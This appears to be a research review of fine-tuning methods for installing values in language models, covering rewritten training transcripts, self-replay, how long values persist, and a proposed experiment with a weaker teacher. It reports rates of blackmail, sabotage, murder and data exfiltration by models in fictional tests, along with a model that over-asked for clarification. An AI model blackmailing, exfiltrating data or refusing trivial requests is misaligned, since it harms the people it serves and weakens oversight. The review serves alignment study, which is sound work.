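The rewriting step comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop Anthropic's models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down similar temptations, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then wrote new transcripts with an added instruction that led the assistant to reason openly about its ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. With this data, misconduct fell to about 3%.

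In a third dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist a temptation itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its conduct. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit its written principles, misconduct rose to 19%.

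Training on scenarios that resemble the test had a further drawback. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

de la Fuente and Conmy repeated the comparison on a small scale. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems whose solutions end with the answer in a box, then asked it about gifts, facts and technical problems. The student boxed 10% of these answers. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant opening sentence about a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5%, and nobody has explained why. Part of the benefit credited to reasons may therefore come from some other effect of adding text.

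The animal-welfare experiment has a better control. GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers once more, keeping the same advice but giving practical reasons for it, for example that moving a spider outside avoids a mess. Students trained on this version showed less concern for animals in new situations.

The student needs good reasons, and a weak teacher might hold the right values but explain them too poorly for the student to apply them elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar procedure, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote answers for Gemini 3 Flash. The traits carried over to long conversations and tasks with tools, with little change in capability. The team advises developers on a budget to save their best model for criticising and rewriting the answers, since that step seems to matter most.

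The writer's conduct matters as well as its capability. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct. They mostly trained Sonnet 4 or its base model, so the writer was nearly the same model as the student, with extra instructions.

A student can also apply a value too broadly. When Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the student began asking for it everywhere, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Each training example was reasonable, but the dataset contained too few cases where asking was unnecessary.

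### Replay, step by step

Replay adds such ordinary cases, using the student's own answers. Before any fine-tuning, the student answers a set of everyday prompts. The developer shuffles these answers in with the examples that teach the value, then trains the student on the mixture. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the total loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

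where $\lambda$ sets how much the replay counts. With simple shuffling, the share of replay text in the mixture does this job. Since a model's own text should hardly change it, the replay loss has almost no effect at first and pulls back only as the new examples change how the student handles ordinary prompts.

de la Fuente and Conmy tested replay on a larger model, using data from *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) by Li, Wichers and colleagues. That work trains a model in two stages. In midtraining, the model reads synthetic documents about a written set of principles, and in the second stage it learns from chat responses that follow them. The principles here were a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make a model less likely to harm others for its own sake. The student was Qwen3-32B, and Claude Opus had written the 9,963 chat responses, including their reasoning.

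The replay data were 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to generic prompts, which made up 23% of the mixture. The team measured misconduct as the average rate of murder and exfiltration (secretly moving material out of a system) in fictional scenarios. The runs in this table skipped the midtraining stage.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Claude's responses only | 48.0% | 2–3% |
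| Responses on the same principles written by Qwen3-32B | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude's responses with replay mixed in from the start | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude's responses first, replay afterwards | 71.2% | 41.0% |

In each of three training runs, mixing in replay from the start preserved nearly all of the student's skill and most of the improvement in conduct. Adding replay afterwards restored the skill but returned misconduct to about its original level. The last row comes from an older series of runs, and misconduct scores can shift between testing sessions, but the 37-point gap is far larger than the shifts the team observed.

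A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how the order can matter. Suppose the value is fully installed when $a + b = 2$ and the skill is intact when $b = 0$, so that the loss on the mixture is

$$\mathcal{L} = (a+b-2)^2 + \lambda b^2$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ both start at 0. Training on the value alone raises each to 1, which installs the value but damages the skill. Replay afterwards brings $b$ back to 0, but $a + b$ falls to 1, so half of the value is lost. Training on both losses from the start can settle at $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, which keeps both the value and the skill.

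A real model can keep both the installed value and its skill only if it has enough spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that small models trained on huge amounts of text had to give up old knowledge to learn anything new, even with replay, while larger models forgot less. This favours strong students, provided their developers haven't already trained them close to capacity.

### Replay text from another model

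The replay text apparently has to suit the student. With the same 2,956 prompts, the student scored 38.9% on GPQA when Claude Sonnet wrote the replay answers and 71.7% when the answers were Qwen's own. Misconduct stayed at 1% to 2% in both cases. This was a single run with one outside writer, but it suggests that not all varied, harmless text protects a student's skill.

Marek and colleagues saw something similar when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The student forgot more when they also trained it to predict text from another model's pretraining data than when they used no replay. The same text worked well when they instead penalised the student for changing its original next-token probabilities on that text, so it didn't have to learn to write like the outside source. A developer who has the student's weights can therefore use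 almost any text for replay, as long as the training target is the student's own earlier predictions.

Leaving out the most surprising tokens is another partial remedy. When de la Fuente and Conmy ignored the 5% of Claude's tokens to which Qwen3-32B assigned the lowest probability, the student scored 63.3% on GPQA with 4.3% misconduct. The installed value evidently didn't depend on those tokens. Combining this method with replay resulted in 14.0% misconduct, more than with replay alone.

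The student lost some of its GPQA score because it didn't finish answering every question. In a run that trained all the weights on Claude's responses alone, it gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original model. It got 50.5% of all questions right, or about 71% of those it finished. That second figure is similar to the original's overall accuracy, but the student finished mostly the easier questions, and the original did better on those same questions. With replay, the student finished 96% of the questions and scored 65.2%.

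### How long an installed value lasts

Adding replay after the value is already in place amounts to further harmless training, which any deployed model may undergo. To see how much of a value such training removes, let $M$ be the rate of misconduct:

$$\text{share erased} = \frac{M_{\text{later}} - M_{\text{installed}}}{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{installed}}}$$

de la Fuente and Conmy took two finished versions of Qwen3-32B from the *Model Spec Midtraining* work and trained both on the student's own answers to generic prompts. At the worst point, the version that had learned only from chat responses had lost 88% of its improvement. The version that had first read the synthetic documents had lost 39%. If the original model misbehaves in 42% of tests and the value cuts this to 10%, those losses would bring misconduct back to 38% and 22%. Each curve comes from one training run, so the direction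 is more reliable than the size.

Before the further training, the version trained on the documents also scored higher on GPQA (56.6% versus 46.0%) and had a lower misconduct rate (4.3% versus 12.3%), but its murder rate was higher (8.7% versus 4.7%).

Smaller comparisons suggest that the later training method also matters. Continuing to train the same LoRA weights erased more of the value than adding a new set or training the whole model. Values lasted about equally well whether they were installed with LoRA or by training all the weights.

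The original student's answers may help to erase the value. They come from a model that still misbehaves in more than 40% of tests and has nearly the same weights as the student now learning from them. Dispositions pass most easily between models with similar weights, so the student may be relearning its old conduct. If so, replaying answers the model wrote after acquiring the value should do less harm. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method for preserving skills, in which the latest version of the model answers old prompts and a filter keeps the good answers. Replaying low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay, so the filter would be important for a student whose skill has already suffered. Nobody appears to have tried this method for preserving values.

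Synthetic documents don't always make a value durable. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used either documents or question-and-answer pairs to teach Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals. On their test of compassionate reasoning, the document-trained model scored 76.8% and the model trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%. After training on 2,500 unrelated chat examples, the models scored 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The document-trained model's lead had disappeared, even though the documents had supplied 27 times as many relevant training tokens as the question-and-answer pairs.

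Longer training of a different kind can also hide the effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and a second copy was trained on documents about systems that behave badly. Both copies then learned to reason through SFT and reinforcement learning. They still differed on questions close to the documents, but on tests with tools they behaved about as well as each other and as a copy trained on neither set. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that alignment learned in pretraining held up under later harmless fine-tuning.

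Kutasov and colleagues report that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but this later training rewarded harmless conduct, so it kept exercising the value. OpenAI's reasoning training included no safety training. The two results are compatible if a value lasts mainly when later training keeps exercising it.

Reinforcement learning may itself make a value more resistant to later training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared a model rewarded for beneficial traits with a version from before that training, after training both to give bad medical advice. The earlier version's score on general questions about alignment fell by 0.46, while the rewarded model's fell by 0.07. A large amount of any kind of reinforcement learning might have had some of this effect.

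A developer could also start earlier, during pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents for a model with 3 billion weights. The model made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas when the reflections appeared throughout pretraining. Adding them only at the end made it harder to trick into harmful answers but did not improve its choices in the dilemmas. This option suits a developer who is about to train a new model. The developer's existing models would have to write the reflections, and they may well be weaker than the new one.

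Fine-tuning can install a value with less training, but it also takes little training to remove one. About 10,000 responses changed Qwen3-32B's conduct, and a few thousand ordinary answers reversed the change. Anyone who can fine-tune the model could therefore remove the value, perhaps without meaning to. A developer who installs a value this way should test for it after every later round of training and keep some of the original examples in the mixture. Bad dispositions may be harder to remove, since the tolerance for harm in Tang and Yen's students partly survived later safety training.

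### The missing test with a weaker teacher

The outside teachers in these fine-tuning experiments were mostly stronger than their students. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost certainly stronger. GPT-4.1's advantage is less clear, because it is an older model that doesn't reason before answering, and Qwen3.5-4B already did well on GPQA. None of the experiments used a teacher known from test scores to be weaker than its student.

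Qwen3-32B would be a convenient student for such a test, since its results with a strong teacher are known. It would need two teachers that score clearly below it on GPQA, MATH and TriviaQA, one a small Qwen model and the other from an unrelated family. Each teacher should have versions with and without the value, like the matched teachers in Tang and Yen's experiments, and all four versions should answer the same 10,000 or so prompts. The student would then train on each set of answers in three ways: without replay, with its own replay mixed in from the start, and with its own replay added afterwards. That makes 12 combinations, or 36 training runs with three random seeds each.

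Researchers should measure skill on factual questions and mathematics as well as GPQA, and count unfinished answers separately. They should then train all the students on several thousand harmless examples to see what remains.

If the unfamiliar style causes the damage, the small Qwen teacher should reduce the student's skill less than the unrelated teacher does, and replay should recover most of the loss with either teacher. If the student's skill is instead falling toward its teacher's level, the two teachers should do similar harm when their scores are similar. Some prompts should involve facts that the teachers get wrong, to test whether the student adopts their values without their mistakes.

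One more student should train on answers it wrote itself after reading the principles, with replay mixed in. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers, without replay, cut its misconduct from over 40% to 12.1%. A weaker teacher would be worth using only if it improved on that.
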